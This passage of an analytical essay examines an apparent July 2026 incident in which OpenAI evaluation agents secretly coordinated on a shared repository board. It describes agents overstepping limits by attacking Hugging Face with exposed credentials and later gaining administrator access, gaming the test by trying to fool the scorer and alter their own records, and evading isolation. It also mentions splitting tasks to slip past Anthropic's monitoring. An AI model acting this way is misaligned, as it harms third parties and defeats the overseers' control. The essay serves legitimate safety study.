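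Removing the training also left the model with less money. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 ended the year in Vending-Bench 2 with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the lower setting called High, the figures were $5,787 and $7,971. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 did worse because it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents. Honest agents that are easy to exploit have the same weakness as the unconditional cooperators in the simpler games. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve business skills without bringing back the misconduct. Piche and colleagues achieved a similar goal, but only in small two-player games.

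## OpenAI's agents that organised themselves in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Unlike Anthropic, which put its agents into groups on purpose, OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, and gave it a separate task and no means of contacting the others. In July 2026, about 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

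On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. METR had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The counts of messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

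### Four days on a message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be used to obtain the flag.

On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was one of these. It had noticed other agents using the same internal software repository, so it left a request for help where they could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

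The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and any of the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer began assigning work. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that started with it. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with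 easier ones, while others tried to alter their own records or interfere with the scoring.

The attack grew out of this search. The founder had asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, where it hoped to find useful data. On 10 July, another agent found some that people had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent confirmed the method, a third set up a place on the board to organise the work, and a fourth got deeper into the system and became a leading coordinator. The rest took on particular "lanes" of work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

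Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

The agents also developed rules that let any of them claim shared work, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked on the board for consent. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The rules didn't always work well. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

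### What they hoped to find

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that they mostly wanted to know how the test was scored. Its analysis labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
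| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. METR did not inspect these labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a primary cause of the incident. METR's account fits better, because most agents already had the flag and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

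The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it, and a few others that limited what they did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the group's experiments could easily ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. METR calls them "self-risking experiments" and writes of "a number of cases" in which agents crashed or ended their own runs while sending the board useful information. It gives no total. It describes four agents in some detail that agreed to such an experiment:

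- One agreed to disable the program it had to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the experiment failed, it could not get the original back.
- One volunteered to try to force a reset that might crash it for good. Its transcript ends right after the attempt.
- One had promised to take part in an experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, and it decided to do so, though METR did not confirm that it went through with it.
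- One had a very large budget left and questioned whether ending its run was worthwhile. After others urged it on, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR could not determine what came of the attempt.

As the agents saw it, they gave up little by making these sacrifices. Three of the four believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the calculated flag, and the volunteer for the reset had little budget left. The coordinators often sent recruiters to look for agents with little left to lose.

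Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that an experiment which ends its run has a 10 per cent chance of enabling 300 others to pass. A purely selfish agent would not run the experiment, because it would lose 0.02 of a pass on average and gain nothing. But the others would gain 30 passes on average, so an agent that valued each of their passes at a thousandth of its own would run it (0.03 against 0.02). The agents' behaviour therefore shows that they gave some weight to others' success, though possibly very little.

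The agents could lose far more than they thought. An agent that ended its run without handing in the calculated flag gave up a guaranteed pass, and the experiment could not have helped the others much, because they could also have passed by handing in the calculated flag.

Not every agent accepted the risk. One agent invented a type of experiment that involved leaving behind a script to report on the scorer after the agent had finished. It removed its own script minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its own result outweighed the likely benefit.

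The story reached a wider audience in November through i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), which describes one case and three possible explanations that Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers as hypotheses. The first is that models trained to be agreeable may give in to pressure, the second is that they may have learned self-sacrifice from human writing, and the third is that developers may have trained them in groups rewarded for a shared result. The first fits the agent that tried to delay, but not the agents that left reporting scripts soon after hearing of the idea, apparently without pressure. The second is hard to test because every large language model was trained on text about self-sacrifice.

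### An unusual test

OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure its models' full capabilities. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. They all used a repository that did not isolate its users from one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

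These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often released models would do the same. But they don't fully explain the message board, because the agents had made one before, during training on quite ordinary tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a protein database file it could not reach, and left a note in the repository asking others to upload it. By the next day, other agents had begun to find such notes, and over time the notes grew into a message board.

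### Why they worked together

OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and believes the unauthorised communication began when models generalised from this training. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks that training models as subagents, which carry out parts of a job for an orchestrating agent, may also explain why they deferred to each other. Some of the agents' reasoning is consistent with this. The agent that asked for a delay had earlier written, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." OpenAI also found that serious unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model.

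That increase may have another cause. If agents that shared information scored better, training would have reinforced sharing even without subagent training. Only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining, so deference probably doesn't explain most of the attack. METR did not investigate the training. A proper test would compare two versions of the model that differed only in whether they had worked as subagents. Anderson notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across supposedly separate runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that it would help to know whether Anthropic trains its models similarly.

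The agents were also mostly copies of one model. Anthropic blamed similarity for several of its own results, and it may explain why OpenAI's agents immediately understood terse messages that the investigators struggled to interpret. Two agents also invented the same kind of personal mailbox about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other. But similarity alone would not make copies help each other. The three Claude agents with incompatible tasks were copies too, and they attacked each other's work. OpenAI's agents also didn't always act alike, and some ignored instructions that others obeyed.

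Self-interest explains more of the sharing. It is a good explanation of why agents used the board, but not of why they contributed so much to it. An agent with an impossible task had almost no chance alone, and posting a finding usually took little effort. METR believes that the group achieved results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved by itself. However, an agent could have read the board without contributing, as a selfish player in a public goods game would. METR did not notice such free-riding, and it found few explicit exchanges of favours.

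Finally, the agents on the board were not a representative sample. Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, and that they might then have welcomed a justification for what they were doing. OpenAI's figures support the first claim. Before the incident, none of its models had solved any of a group of 198 tasks, which make up 22 per cent of the 898 tasks in the test but 93 per cent of those discussed on the board.

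This is the best-supported of the four explanations, though it mainly explains which agents were present. Copies of one model have the same weights, so an agent that was "inclined to cheat" may have differed from the others only in having a hopeless task and plenty of time. The explanation also means that the participation rate of over 90 per cent is weak evidence of how most copies would respond to an invitation to attack a company.

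### Groups and their members

Anderson argues more broadly that a group of individually safe agents isn't necessarily safe. Three agents that each know a third of a password can together open a lock that none of them could open alone. A group can also lack a property that all its members have. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents which would each accept correction from people can be impossible to correct as a group.

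His example is a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers used Claude to split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave these to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect that the tasks were harmful in combination.

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that a group can have abilities its members lack, because the agents built on each other's discoveries. It is weaker evidence that the group made its members behave worse. On 13 May, an agent in a training run had already used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, and OpenAI does not report that any other agent encouraged it. In July, agents did cite their peers' actions as a reason to continue, but they may have been justifying something they would have done anyway. To test this, researchers would need to give the same model the same impossible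 tasks with no way for agents to communicate, and count how many attack an outside company.

Anderson makes the more speculative claim that such groups will tend towards larger goals. He gives three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to form a group. Within a group, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. And when people or accidents break up groups, the most persistent ones survive.

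The July agents provide some support for this. Two thirds of METR's sample had a general interest in infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI saw agents stop reasoning about their own tasks and pursue whatever might be useful to the collective. Between 13 and 19 July, after the period METR studied, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

But the group's greater access doesn't show that its aim grew, and Anderson acknowledges that it remained focused on its test. The coordinator with the large budget seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the programs they had to attack. A few days is also a short time to observe goals drifting.

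Anderson's example of a group surviving is also weak, because no group survived. OpenAI wiped the first message board on 6 July without recognising what it was, and agents in new runs set up another two days later. The agent that founded the main July board did not know that an earlier one existed. The model evidently tended to create such boards. That tendency would be more worrying than one persistent group, because it would remain after OpenAI stopped the agents.

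### Whether the agents learned to cooperate

The July runs were tests, so the agents' weights did not change, but the agents did learn from each other within the runs. The first mailbox, on 9 July, never received a message. The second received a few, and an agent that saw a later mailbox copied the idea, reasoning that its own mailbox would be easier to search than the crowded main board. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, at least 19 agents adopted a system of digital signatures to prove who had written a message. The agents learned these conventions in context, much like the groups of language models that settled on a shared name, but their conventions had a practical purpose and no researcher set up the game.

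According to OpenAI, the agents' efforts did not improve their scores at all, so they did not learn in July that helping others benefits the helper. Because the agents were no better off, the outcome was not cooperation in the first section's sense. If they had succeeded in cheating together, it would have been collusion, and Hugging Face would have borne much of the harm.

The willingness to help must have come from earlier training. OpenAI trained the main model while the first message board existed, so the model may have earned higher rewards by exchanging information there. That would be learned cooperation in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI has not shown that it happened. Subagent training and human writing are also possible sources. An experiment on the model could help show which of these contributed, but METR had no access to it. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model and says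 its own researchers can't use it either.
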